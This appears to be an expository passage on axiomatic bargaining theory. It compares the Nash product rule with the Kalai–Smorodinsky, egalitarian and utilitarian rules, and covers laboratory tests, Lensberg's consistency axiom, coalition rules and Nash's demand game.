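Under scale invariance, a rule can't take into account that one person needs something more than another does. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, gives the example of two people who want the same indivisible item. One would pay $100 for it and the other $50. If those figures are a fair measure of what the item is worth to them, it seems reasonable to give it to the first person. Scale invariance requires the rule to treat this case the same as one in which both would pay $50.

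The defence is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities contain no information about need, because their units are arbitrary. Anyone who wants to compare needs must use other information, and bargainers have a reason to exaggerate their own needs.

Unlike the product rule, two well-known rules compare utilities between players. The egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of utilities. The two rules respond to the same information in opposite ways. In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, the European Union wants a low tariff and the candidate country wants a high one. Suppose we double the Union's utility from every agreement. The product rule leaves the tariff at 1/2. The egalitarian rule raises it to 2/3, because the Union now needs less of a concession to gain as much as the candidate does. The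 utilitarian rule lowers it to zero, because the Union gains more from each cut than the candidate loses. Saying that a rule should take account of need doesn't settle which rule to use, because someone who gets twice as much utility from each unit needs fewer units to reach a given level but also benefits more from each one.

The egalitarian rule satisfies a very strong form of monotonicity, since no one ever loses when the group gains options. Kıbrıs credits Kalai with proving that it is the only rule with this property that also satisfies a weak form of Pareto optimality, symmetry, and invariance to changes in the zeros of the utility scales. But in some problems it leaves gains unused, because it doesn't allow one person to gain more if the others can't. The utilitarian rule doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so it can leave someone worse off than if the talks had failed, unless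 we restrict it to agreements that everyone prefers to disagreement.

The relative utilitarian rule divides each person's gain by the most that person could gain, then maximises the sum of these fractions. Doubling someone's utilities doubles both numbers in their fraction and leaves its value unchanged, so the rule satisfies scale invariance.

*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that the objections to independence and to scale invariance apply in different circumstances. If the group already has an accepted measure of welfare, the usual criticism of independence does not apply, because the best option in a large set is still the best after other options are removed. But scale invariance then looks doubtful, since the measure gives the units meaning. Peitler divides the cases in the same way, assuming independence in full only when utilities are comparable across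 people and otherwise letting the choice depend on each person's best outcome.

The product rule satisfies both axioms by comparing only proportional gains. A critic can still ask whether proportional gains are the right thing to compare. That question matters most for how the rule treats cautious people.

### Why caution costs

For someone who receives a share x and gets nothing from disagreement, the ratio u′(x)/u(x) measures how fast her utility grows relative to its current level. If people divide a good and each gets some of it, the product of their utilities is largest when this ratio is the same for all of them. The ratio also measures how much risk she would take, since she would accept a probability of breakdown of up to about h × u′(x)/u(x) in exchange for a small extra amount h.

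When the three people divide one unit, a share of x gives A and B utility x and gives C utility √x. At an equal split, A and B would each accept up to about a 2.9% risk of breakdown for another hundredth of the good, while C would accept only about 1.5%. At the Nash solution, where they have 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, all three would accept a risk of about 2.4%. C is now as willing to take a chance as the others because her smaller share gives her less to lose. In general, if each person's utility is xᵃ, with an exponent a between 0 and 1 that is lower for more cautious people, the product rule divides the good in proportion to the exponents.

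This is plausible as a description of bargaining, since someone who fears a breakdown is easy to pressure, but it's much harder to defend as a principle of fairness. A person's utility may flatten out because she is poor and the first few dollars matter far more to her than the rest. The product rule would then give her less because a breakdown would hurt her more. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining rule as a prediction and using it as advice to an arbitrator, and notes that different applications may call for different axioms.

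The product rule also gives people a reason to lie to an arbitrator about their attitude to risk. If C convinces him that she is indifferent to risk, her share rises from 0.2 to a third. Kıbrıs reports that Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that each of two bargainers does best to claim the least cautious utility function consistent with their preferences over sure outcomes, whatever the other claims. When two people divide a single good, both therefore claim to be indifferent to risk, and the rule gives them half each.

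### The rival rules on one example

Switching to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't help C. Each person's maximum utility is 1, so the rule gives all three equal utilities. If that common utility is s, A and B each need a share of s and C needs s², so 2s + s² = 1. This gives s = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and C's share is about 0.172. The egalitarian rule gives the same division here.

The utilitarian rule gives C more of the good until a little more would add as much to A's or B's utility as to hers. This happens when her share x satisfies 1/(2√x) = 1, so she gets 0.25. A and B get the other 0.75, and the rule allows any division of it between them, even one that gives A all of it, because every division gives the same total utility. The relative utilitarian rule gives the same results, because everyone's best possible gain is already 1.

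The last column of the table shows the results if we write C's utility as 2√x instead of √x. Both functions represent the same choices between lotteries.

| Rule | Shares of A, B and C | Utilities of A, B and C | Shares if C's utilities double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.447 | no change |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.414, 0.414, 0.172 | 0.414 each | no change |
| Egalitarian | 0.414, 0.414, 0.172 | 0.414 each | 0.472, 0.472, 0.056 |
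| Utilitarian | 0.75 for A and B together, 0.25 for C | 0.75 for A and B together, 0.5 for C | 0, 0, 1 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.75 for A and B together, 0.25 for C | 0.75 for A and B together, 0.5 for C | no change |

If only A and C were dividing the good, the order would be reversed. C would get 0.382 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, 0.333 under the product rule and 0.25 under the utilitarian rule. When B joins, C's share falls to 0.172 and 0.2 under the first two rules but stays at 0.25 under the third. With more people, the level of utility that everyone can reach is lower, and C can reach a low level with a very small share because her utility is the square root of her share. Under the utilitarian rule, her share depends only on how much a little more of the good would add to each person's utility, and that doesn't change when another person like A arrives. We therefore can't say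 in general that one of these rules gives cautious people more than another.

In this example, the rules differ almost entirely in how they divide utility among the players. Total utility is 1.25 under the utilitarian rule, 1.247 under the product rule and 1.243 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

### A coin toss that beats both its outcomes

Peitler's main objection to the product rule concerns lotteries. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. If she gives it to either person outright, the product of their utilities is 0. If she tosses a coin, each has an expected utility of 1/2, and the product is 1/4. So the product rule ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results.

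No one who maximises expected utility could have this ranking, because they value a lottery at the average of the values of its outcomes, and an average can't be larger than both of the numbers in it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks the coin toss. Independence makes a group's choices consistent, as Peters and Wakker showed, but the group may still treat risk differently from its members.

Peitler turns this objection into two axioms for rules that can choose several agreements at once. *No benefit of randomisation* requires that if the rule chooses an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, it still chooses that agreement when lotteries become available. *Convexity* requires that if lotteries are available and the rule chooses two agreements, it also chooses every lottery over them. He adds Pareto optimality, scale invariance and weakened forms of symmetry and independence. His symmetry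 axiom requires only that the set of chosen agreements treats the players alike, so the rule may choose both "A gets the item" and "B gets the item". His independence axiom applies only when each player's best outcome remains available. Only the relative utilitarian rule satisfies all six axioms. The product rule satisfies all of them except *no benefit of randomisation*.

For two players the proof is short. Set each player's disagreement utility at 0 and best outcome at 1.

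- Suppose the only Pareto optimal agreements are worth (1, x) and (x, 1). By Pareto optimality and symmetry, the rule chooses both.
- Now allow lotteries. By the two new axioms, the rule still chooses both agreements and also every lottery over them. These are all the feasible points where the utilities add up to 1 + x, and Pareto optimality excludes everything else.
- Any other problem fits inside one of this kind, with x chosen so that the line where utilities add up to 1 + x just touches the problem's frontier. By weak independence, the rule chooses the points where they touch, which have the largest sum.

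The argument extends to any number of players. If we drop scale invariance and restore the full independence axiom, it leads to the ordinary utilitarian rule instead.

The natural reply is that the coin toss is fair because it gives two people with equal claims to the item an equal chance of getting it. Peitler thinks this intuition has other sources. People may care about the procedure itself, and feel better about losing a public coin toss than about being passed over. The toss then gives them extra utility, so an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can prefer it. We may also like the toss because it breaks a tie, which his rule allows, or because it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend.

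To set all this aside, he imagines an unbiased arbitrator, two people who care only about who gets the item, and a randomising device that sometimes destroys it. Suppose the device destroys the item 99% of the time and otherwise gives each person an equal chance of getting it. Each then has an expected utility of 0.005, so the product is tiny but positive. Handing the item to one of them would make the product zero, so the product rule would choose the device instead, and would do so for any probability of destruction below 1. The relative utilitarian rule would not accept any chance of destruction.

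This is a strong case against using the product rule to advise an arbitrator, but a weaker one against the rule as an account of bargaining, where nobody chooses on the group's behalf. Each of the two people has a veto, and neither gains anything by letting the other have the item, but both gain from a coin toss. The same difficulty arises in Peitler's own bargaining game, in which players propose an agreement together with a claim about how much each of them would gain from it, and others can test a claim that looks inflated. The game leads only to relative utilitarian agreements that make every player strictly better off than disagreement. Peitler has to assume that at least one such agreement exists, which rules out his own example of the indivisible item when lotteries are unavailable.

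The relative utilitarian rule can also choose very one-sided agreements. In one of Steinerberger's examples, two people can split a unit in any way, or accept an agreement that gives the first person 1 and the second 0.01. The rule chooses this agreement because its sum is larger than that of any split, though only by 0.01. The product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give each person about half. Steinerberger compares the first person to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

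### Agreements that a group cannot rank

The product rule ranks any two agreements. In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Nakada and Nakamura argue that a group that cares about several things at once can't be expected to rank every pair.

Suppose a committee is choosing between an equal agreement that gives everyone rather little and an unequal one with a much larger total. It can't decide which is better, so it accepts both. Then someone finds a second equal agreement that is better for everyone than the first, though its total is still lower than the unequal one's. The committee should now drop the first equal agreement and keep the other two. But the usual version of the independence axiom for rules that can accept several agreements rules this out, because it requires that if the committee accepted two agreements before and still accepts one of them, it must also accept the other.

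Nakada and Nakamura weaken the axiom to permit such choices, and keep efficiency, continuity and scale invariance. The rules that satisfy these axioms are the coarse Nash solutions. Each starts from a list of changes that count as improvements and chooses every agreement that no available change would improve. They describe a change from x to y by the difference in the logarithm of each player's gain, log yᵢ − log xᵢ. The list must include every change that benefits everyone, exclude every change that benefits no one, and include the sum of any two changes on it.

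If every change with a positive sum of differences counts as an improvement, the result is the product rule. If only changes that benefit everyone count, the rule accepts every point on the frontier. An intermediate rule might count a change as an improvement if it benefits everyone or raises the product by more than 15%. For the three people who divide one unit, moving from an equal split to the Nash solution raises the product by only 11.5%, so this rule accepts both. It also accepts the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and the utilitarian division in which A and B get 0.375 each, since their products are within 2% of the maximum. It rejects shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because moving from there to the Nash solution raises the product by a third.

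Another kind of coarse solution suits a group that disagrees about bargaining power. Suppose some members think all three people should have equal weight, and others think A should have twice the weight of B or C. A change counts as an improvement only if it raises the weighted product under both sets of weights. The rule then accepts every division that gives A between 0.4 and 4/7 of the good and gives B twice as much as C.

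Each of these rules always allows at least one agreement that maximises a weighted product of utilities, with the same weights in every problem. If the rule treats the players alike, the Nash solution is always among the agreements it allows. So a group that rejects complete rankings but keeps the other axioms can accept other agreements too, but can't rule out the Nash solution. The answer is then less definite, and the axioms don't determine how much wider the choice should be.

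### Tests in the laboratory

In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of people under three sets of conditions. The subjects' agreements fitted symmetry and independence but consistently violated scale invariance. Nydegger and Owen suggested that people compare each other's gains whenever they can.

Experiments of this kind treated money as if it were utility, although the theory explains differences between bargainers by differences in their utilities. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this problem by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player could win either a large or a small prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of the large one. If we set the utility of the small prize at 0 and that of the large prize at 1, a player's utility is her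 fraction of the tickets, whatever her attitude to risk. Changing the size of a prize only changes the unit of her utility.

Suppose two players divide lottery tickets that set their chances of winning a prize, which is $30 for the first player and $10 for the second. A player who loses gets nothing. The product rule gives each player half the tickets, but equal expected winnings would require giving 25% to the first and 75% to the second. Experiments by Roth and his colleagues found a bias towards equal money that seemed to depend on what the players knew about each other's payoffs. Nash's theory does not account for such an effect, because the feasible set is the same whether or not the players know each other's prizes. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) designed a further experiment to separate the effects of different pieces of information held by different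 bargainers.

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports the most thorough recent test. In the experiment, 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo played in anonymous pairs. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could chat and exchange offers freely. The hens laid eggs that the players sold for real money. Over as many as twelve rounds, the experimenters varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each player would have if they disagreed, and whether one player paid tax on high earnings.

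About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens. When the players' positions were identical, 44 of 51 pairs in Paris and 50 of 54 in Tokyo divided the hens equally. To test scale invariance, the experimenters gave one player hens that laid two eggs each instead of one. The product rule still predicts 75 hens each, but players usually agreed on 50 hens for the one with the better hens and 100 for the other, which gave them equal earnings. Across all rounds, a player whose hens each laid one more egg received about 16 fewer hens.

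To test independence, Navarro and Veszteg taxed 66% of whatever one player earned above the value of 75 hens. The tax didn't affect the even division but lowered the most that this player could get, much like the cap on B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have lowered the taxed player's share to about 66 hens, but the overwhelming majority of pairs still divided the hens equally. When the tax did affect the earnings that players usually agreed on, the taxed player got about 11 fewer units of money, which fits monotonicity.

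The support for independence is therefore only weak evidence for the product rule, since dividing the money equally satisfies both independence and monotonicity. Equal division was the most common agreement in the experiment, even when it required a sacrifice. In one round, the favoured player could have earned 180 units by walking away, but the most common agreement gave both players 100. Fewer than half of the agreements in that round gave both players at least what they would have earned without one. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would choose an agreement that gave a player less than that.

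However, few favoured players accepted equal division when it would have cost them 62% or more of what they could get by refusing. On average, the agreements were closest to a rule that divides the money equally unless this leaves someone worse off than disagreement, in which case that person gets their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. Steinerberger cites other experiments, by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, in which people came closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

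In a later experiment, reported in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg (2025) varied both the payoffs and what the players knew about each other. Scale invariance held when the relevant information was private. In general, changing the zero of a player's payoff scale had little effect on the agreement, but changing the unit had a larger one. This suggests that people want to compare their gains and stop only when they lack the information to do so.

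We can defend scale invariance against all of these results. If people care about equality, their utility isn't just the money they earn, and doubling the value of one player's hens changes more than the unit of utility. Navarro and Veszteg acknowledge that their test assumes selfish players. But under this defence, we would have to measure how much each person dislikes inequality before we could predict an agreement, and we would lose the simple calculations that make the product rule attractive.

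The habits people bring to the laboratory don't necessarily last either. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues trained different groups of subjects to use one of four bargaining solutions, then had them play a simple bargaining game of Nash's over an extended period. In the long run, the median subject behaved as though maximising his or her own earnings, often to within a fraction of a penny. The researchers concluded that studying fairness norms can't replace studying strategy.

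## What changes in the axioms when there are three or more players?

Nash's theorem doesn't change, since its proof works for any number of players. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, suggests that Nash stated it only for two players because in a larger group some players might make deals among themselves, which his model leaves out. In a pure bargaining problem, they would gain nothing from such deals.

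Larger groups raise questions that can't come up with two people. Some players might settle and leave while the others keep bargaining, and the rule might then give those who remain something different from what it first gave them. Two players might also merge and send a single negotiator. Nash's axioms don't cover either case, because they only compare problems with the same players. Allowing the number of players to vary leads to a new argument for the product rule and a new objection to it.

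### Players who leave with their payoffs

Lensberg imagines a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who can build a house for a fixed sum and ask an arbiter to divide the money. The bricklayer does his part, collects his share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start unless he gets some of the painter's share. If the arbiter sides with the carpenter, the painter will doubt the value of the original contract.

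Consistency rules this out. Suppose the rule picks x from a problem S, and some players then leave with their utilities from x. The reduced problem for the remaining players consists of every utility vector they can have while the departed players keep what x gave them. The remaining players' disagreement utilities stay the same. A rule is consistent if it always gives the remaining players the same utilities in the reduced problem as in S.

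The product rule is consistent because the departed players' gains are constant. They multiply the remaining players' product by the same number for every available agreement, so they can't affect which agreement has the largest product.

In the earlier example, three people divide one unit, where A and B each have utility x for a share of x and C has utility √x. The table shows what happens if A leaves with her share and B and C apply the same rule to the rest. Under the two utilitarian rules, A and B start with equal shares by assumption.

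| Rule | Shares of A, B and C | Left when A leaves | New shares of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.414, 0.414, 0.172 | 0.586 | 0.362, 0.224 |
| Egalitarian | 0.414, 0.414, 0.172 | 0.586 | 0.414, 0.172 |
| Utilitarian | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375, 0.25 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.469, 0.156 |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, C does better by waiting for A to leave and then reopening the talks. A's departure lowers B's best possible utility from 1 to 0.586 but C's only to 0.765, and the rule's outcome depends on these maximums. Under the relative utilitarian rule, B gains from reopening instead.

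The egalitarian rule passes here but fails in some other cases. Suppose three players can have utilities of up to 1, 2 and 3, independently of one another. The rule gives them 1 each, but once the first player has left, it gives the other two players 2 each instead of 1.

### From pairs to larger groups

Harsanyi introduced the consistency axiom in 1959, for pairs of players only. He argued that a player won't accept an agreement if she could win a concession from one other player while everyone else's payoff stays fixed. He proved that if a continuous rule is consistent for pairs and gives the Nash solution in every two-person problem, it also gives the Nash solution in every larger problem.

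The reason is simple when the Pareto frontier is smooth. At the Nash solution of a two-person problem, the slope of the frontier matches weights equal to one divided by each player's gain. If this is true of every pair in a larger group, the same weights match the frontier's slope in every direction. The agreement then maximizes the weighted sum of utilities and gives all players equal weighted gains, and only the Nash solution does both.

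In *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988), Lensberg dropped the assumption about two-person problems and proved that the product rule is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and consistency. Anonymity, which is slightly stronger than symmetry, means that the choice depends only on the shape of the problem and not on who the players are. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is not one of the axioms.

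His proof settles an asymmetric two-person problem by adding more people. Suppose A and B can divide one unit of utility, but B can't take more than 0.6. The product rule gives them half each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 0.625 and B 0.375. The symmetry axiom doesn't apply, because only B faces a cap.

Now suppose A and B sit in a circle with four other players. The group can choose any pair of neighbours to divide one unit of utility, or hold a lottery to choose the pair. The clockwise neighbour can get at most 0.6 of the unit, and each of the other four players gets 0.5. Moving everyone one seat round doesn't change the problem, although swapping two players could, so by anonymity all six get the same utility. Total utility is never more than 3, so by Pareto optimality each gets 0.5.

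If the other four leave with 0.5 each, A and B can still divide a unit between themselves as before. They could also try to get around the cap by passing utility the long way around the circle, from A to her other neighbour and so on until it reaches B. This takes five transfers between five different pairs, so if each pair is equally likely to be drawn, each transfer has probability 1/5. A transfer moves at most 0.5, so the detour brings B at most 0.1 on average and leaves him with at most 0.6, which he could have had anyway. The reduced problem is therefore the same one A and B started with, and by consistency they get half each.

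With only three players, the detour would take two transfers and could give B 0.25, so the reduced problem would be larger than the original. The proof needs more players as the cap gets closer to a half. A cap of 0.51 requires 51 players, and no number is enough for a cap of exactly a half. Lensberg covers such cases, and problems with more than two players, with a further argument that adds one player of a different kind.

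### Why the rule must add logarithms

The circle shows that other rules fail, but not why a product should pass. Another of Lensberg's theorems is more helpful here. It says that any continuous and Pareto optimal rule that is consistent for pairs must maximise a sum

f₁(g₁) + … + fₙ(gₙ),

where gᵢ is player i's gain over disagreement and each fᵢ is an increasing function.

When A leaves, her term in the sum becomes a constant, so B and C still maximise the sum of the other two terms. If the rule instead gave more weight to B's utility relative to C's whenever A was well off, it couldn't reproduce that trade-off after she left, because the problem facing B and C wouldn't include her payoff.

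As in the earlier derivation, scale invariance then requires each function to be a logarithm. Only logarithms turn the doubling of a player's utilities into an added constant, which leaves the choice unchanged. The logarithms can still have different weights, but anonymity makes the weights equal, so the rule maximizes the Nash product.

A weaker axiom, requiring only that the rule be unaffected when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number, would also allow rules based on sums of powers of the gains. Lensberg notes that these range from the utilitarian sum to concern only for the worst-off person, with the product in between.

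A rule that always maximises the same sum also satisfies independence. Lensberg's theorem therefore derives independence from consistency, continuity and Pareto optimality, so anyone who rejects independence must also reject at least one of those axioms. The three axioms also prevent a group's comparisons from forming a cycle. Peters and Wakker found that independence and continuity together do not prevent this once there are three players.

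### How much the theorem depends on

Lensberg's theorem assumes an unlimited supply of potential players. If only three people could ever bargain, another rule would satisfy the same four axioms. Suppose they can choose an agreement worth (1, 1, 1), one worth (1.5, 1.5, 0), or any lottery over the two, and can discard utility. The Nash solution is (1, 1, 1). But the even lottery, worth (1.25, 1.25, 0.5), also satisfies consistency for every pair. If the first player keeps 1.25, for instance, the other two can't move towards (1, 1, 1) without reducing her payoff. So a rule could pick the even lottery in every problem of this shape and the Nash solution in all others, and still be consistent.

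That rule's outcome can jump when the problem changes slightly. Lensberg showed that with continuity as an extra axiom, three potential players are enough, and the rule only needs to be consistent for pairs. Thomson (2020) proves in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* that a weaker form of continuity is sufficient. With only two potential players, consistency requires almost nothing, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies all the other axioms. The argument for the product rule in a two-person problem therefore depends on how the same rule would treat larger groups. Consistency across group sizes is a reasonable requirement for an arbitrator who hears cases of all sizes, but a married couple might fairly object that larger groups are irrelevant to their own bargaining.

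Pareto optimality matters less, since Lensberg shows that it's enough to assume that a person alone takes the best available outcome. If an agreement left some player with an unused gain, everyone else could leave with their payoffs, and the rule would then have to give her that gain. Lensberg and Thomson (1988), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution without Pareto-Optimality*, drop Pareto optimality altogether and find that this allows only one more rule, which always picks disagreement. Roth's shrinking argument had already led to the same two rules from Nash's own axioms.

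The most natural objection to consistency is that the division should depend on each player's best possible outcome, as it does in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When A leaves, B's best outcome falls more than C's, so on this view the division between B and C should change. Driesen (2015) uses a weaker axiom that accounts for how much each player's best outcome changes in the reduced problem.

The axiom also assumes that the departed players keep their payoffs even if the rest fail to agree. That fits the bricklayer, who has his money, but not countries whose budget takes effect only when the last of them signs. (Krishna and Serrano later built a bargaining game in which players really can leave with their shares.)

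Harsanyi's worry about someone reopening the talks doesn't apply when the players can't talk. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers agents in parts of the universe too far apart to interact, who can still cooperate because each one's choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. It argues that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point for them, an option each picks because they expect the others to pick it. This argument depends on the axioms being plausible. For Lensberg's axioms to support it, the agents would have to accept consistency as a sensible principle of division, since nobody can threaten to reopen talks. Treutlein also points out that it is unclear what should count as disagreement, because there are no talks that could break down.

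### More options, and someone must lose

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fares worse with three or more players. Its main attraction for two players was monotonicity. With more players, this axiom requires that a player not lose when new options appear and the best possible gains of all the others stay the same. It follows that if new options leave everyone's best possible gain unchanged, nobody should lose. Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, proved that with three or more players, no rule can satisfy even this weaker requirement together with Pareto optimality and symmetry.

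His proof uses two problems. In the first, A and B can divide up to one unit of utility, and C always gets as much as the two of them together. Every Pareto optimal agreement uses the whole unit, so C gets 1. In the second, the three can have any utilities between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 2. These include every option from the first problem, and each player's highest possible utility is still 1. But the players are now interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give each of them 2/3, and C loses a third of her utility even though the group has only gained options.

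In the first problem, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the disagreement point, because it must give all three players the same fraction of their best outcomes and (0, 0, 0) is the only feasible vector that does. If players can discard utility, the rule gives each of them 1/2, even though C could get 1 without reducing what the other two get.

Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, show that Pareto optimality and monotonicity conflict even without the symmetry axiom. In the earlier two-person example, B could complain that the product rule made him worse off because better opportunities appeared. With three or more players, every Pareto optimal rule gives some player this complaint in some problem, so it is no longer an objection to the product rule in particular.

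One way to keep part of what the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule offered is to exclude the problems where its outcome isn't Pareto optimal. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2009), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion*, use a condition that Peters and Tijs proposed in 1984, which requires that whenever an agreement is not Pareto optimal, each player who isn't already at her best outcome could gain a little without anyone else losing. Under this condition the rule is Pareto optimal for any number of players. Dividing a single good satisfies the condition, because any unused part can go to anyone. Roth's first problem doesn't, because when each player gets 1/2, only C can gain without someone else losing.

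Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, keeps Pareto optimality in every problem but requires monotonicity only when two problems are suitably comparable. His rule measures each player's gain as a fraction of the most she could gain, then raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's first problem, it gives A and B 1/2 each and C her maximum of 1.

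Another way is to require only that no other agreement be better for everyone. This requirement is compatible with symmetry and the weaker form of monotonicity. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) adds two more axioms, and only one rule satisfies them all. With n players, that rule gives each player 1/n of their best possible gain and divides the remainder equally.

Lensberg weakens monotonicity differently. He protects a player from losing only if the new options leave unchanged the set of utilities that the others can have among themselves. In Roth's example this doesn't protect C, because the new options let A and B have more in total. If this axiom replaces scale invariance in his list, alongside Pareto optimality, anonymity and consistency, the only rule left is leximin instead of the product. Leximin makes the worst-off player's utility as large as possible, then the next worst-off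 player's, and so on, so it never accepts a loss to a worse-off player in exchange for a gain to a better-off one. It also isn't continuous. When three players can have up to 1, 2 and 3, leximin gives them those amounts, but a slight rounding of the frontier can bring all three down to about 1.

### Counting copies of a player

Kalai's replication result explains the exponents in the weighted Nash solution as numbers of players. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* states the result for whole-number weights. If each player i with weight wᵢ is replaced by wᵢ copies who all receive the same utility, the ordinary Nash solution of the larger problem gives each copy what the weighted solution gave the original player.

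Suppose a landlord and a tenant can divide one unit of utility, and the tenant has twice the landlord's weight. The weighted rule maximises x × y², where x is the landlord's utility and y is the tenant's, so the landlord gets 1/3 and the tenant gets 2/3. Now suppose the tenant is replaced by a couple with identical interests, each of whom gets the full y. If each of the three people has a veto, the ordinary Nash product is x × y × y, and the landlord again gets 1/3. Weights of 3 and 2 would correspond to a problem with five people.

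A side's bargaining power in this sense is the number of its members who must agree. The result doesn't show that weights always arise this way, and a single negotiator may have a large weight for other reasons.

### Why merging doesn't pay

Suppose three people, A, B and C, divide a unit of money, and each has utility equal to her share. The product rule gives them 1/3 each. If B and C instead send one negotiator and split his winnings equally, there are only two bargainers, and each gets 1/2. A then has 1/2, while B and C have 1/4 each, 25% less than when they bargained separately. This is Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox, which is surprising because people usually join forces to get more.

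Under the product rule, a group gets more when each of its members has a veto. Before the merger, A needed the consent of two people, each with as strong a claim as hers, but afterwards she needed the consent of only one party. The landlord's tenants did well for the same reason, and if they had appointed a single negotiator, their benefit would have dropped from 2/3 to 1/2.

Whether this is a fault in the rule depends on what the merger does. If B and C must each still approve the final deal, both keep their vetoes, so their negotiator should count as two players. By Kalai's result he then gets 2/3, which leaves B and C with 1/3 each, as before. If they have bound themselves to act as one player, 1/4 each is a plausible prediction, and they would do better not to merge. Workers have reasons to form a union that a pure bargaining problem leaves out, since an employer who can hire either of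 two workers alone can play them off against each other.

Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, study a rule for players who already belong to groups, such as unions, parties or the states of a federation. It maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^(1/c₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^(1/cₙ),

where cᵢ is the number of people in player i's group. A group's exponents always add up to 1, so every group has the same total weight, however large it is. With B and C in one group and A on her own, the rule divides the money into 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, the same as after the merger.

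In the example with a cautious third person, C, an alliance between A and B benefits the outsider by raising C's share from 1/5 to 1/3. If B and C form the alliance instead, A gets 4/7, B gets 2/7 and C gets 1/7.

Chae and Heidhues first derived this rule from axioms in 2004. One of their axioms requires that each member of a group of identical players get what she would get if she alone bargained for the group, which amounts to accepting the paradox as correct. Bergantiños and colleagues derive the rule in other ways. One derivation uses scale invariance, independence, Pareto optimality, equal treatment of identical members, and a requirement that all groups get the same total when the players divide a unit of utility. Without that last requirement, the exponents could depend on group size in any way, or could all be 1, which would again give each player 1/3. Bergantiños and colleagues also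 show that five solutions designed for more general games with groups reduce to this rule in pure bargaining problems.

The group rule can violate consistency. If B leaves with her 1/4 of the money, A and C divide the remaining 3/4. If C then counts as a group of one, the rule gives A and C 3/8 each, so C gains by waiting until B leaves. The original division survives only if C keeps the exponent of 1/2 that she had as a member of a pair.

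## Does the product rule emerge when everyone makes one demand?

In 1953, Nash modelled bargaining as a game in which all players simultaneously make a single demand. Each player names the utility she wants. If the demands are jointly feasible, all the players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they all get their disagreement utilities.

On its own, this game hardly narrows down the outcome. In the earlier example, three people divide one unit, where A and B have utility x for a share of x and C has utility √x. Suppose A demands 0.9 and B and C demand 0.05 each. Anyone who asked for more would make the demands incompatible and get nothing, and anyone who asked for less would get less. So these demands are an equilibrium, and so are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and every other division of the whole unit. Subgame perfection doesn't rule any of them out, because everyone moves at once and there are no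 later moves at which to test a threat.

Failure to agree can also be an equilibrium. If two players each demand the whole unit, neither can gain by asking for less. With three players, smaller demands can also prevent agreement. If each demands 0.51, any two demands add up to more than 1, so no player can restore agreement alone, even by asking for nothing. With eleven players, demands of slightly more than a tenth each are enough.

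### Smoothing

Nash's remedy was to make the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let h(x) be the probability that the demands x = (x₁, …, xₙ) succeed. It is 1 for every feasible vector and falls towards 0 outside the feasible set, falling faster when there is less uncertainty. With utilities measured from the disagreement point, player i's expected utility is xᵢ × h(x). Game theorists call this smoothing, because a player's expected utility now falls gradually when she asks for too much instead of dropping to zero at once.

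The product comes in because each player's payoff is her own demand multiplied by a probability that they all share. Consider the demands that maximise

x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ × h(x).

A player can change only her own demand, so the other demands are constants for her. If she could raise xᵢ × h(x), she would also raise the whole expression, which is already at its maximum. No player can therefore gain by changing her demand, so these demands are an equilibrium. When there is very little uncertainty, h is close to zero even a short distance outside the feasible set, so the maximum must lie close to the Nash solution. This argument works for any number of players.

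It shows that the smoothed game always has an equilibrium near the Nash solution, but there could be others elsewhere. To find them, suppose player i raises her demand a little. She gains if the demands still succeed, but they are now less likely to. At an equilibrium just outside the feasible set, the two effects cancel:

h + xᵢ × ∂h/∂xᵢ = 0, or −(∂h/∂xᵢ)/h = 1/xᵢ.

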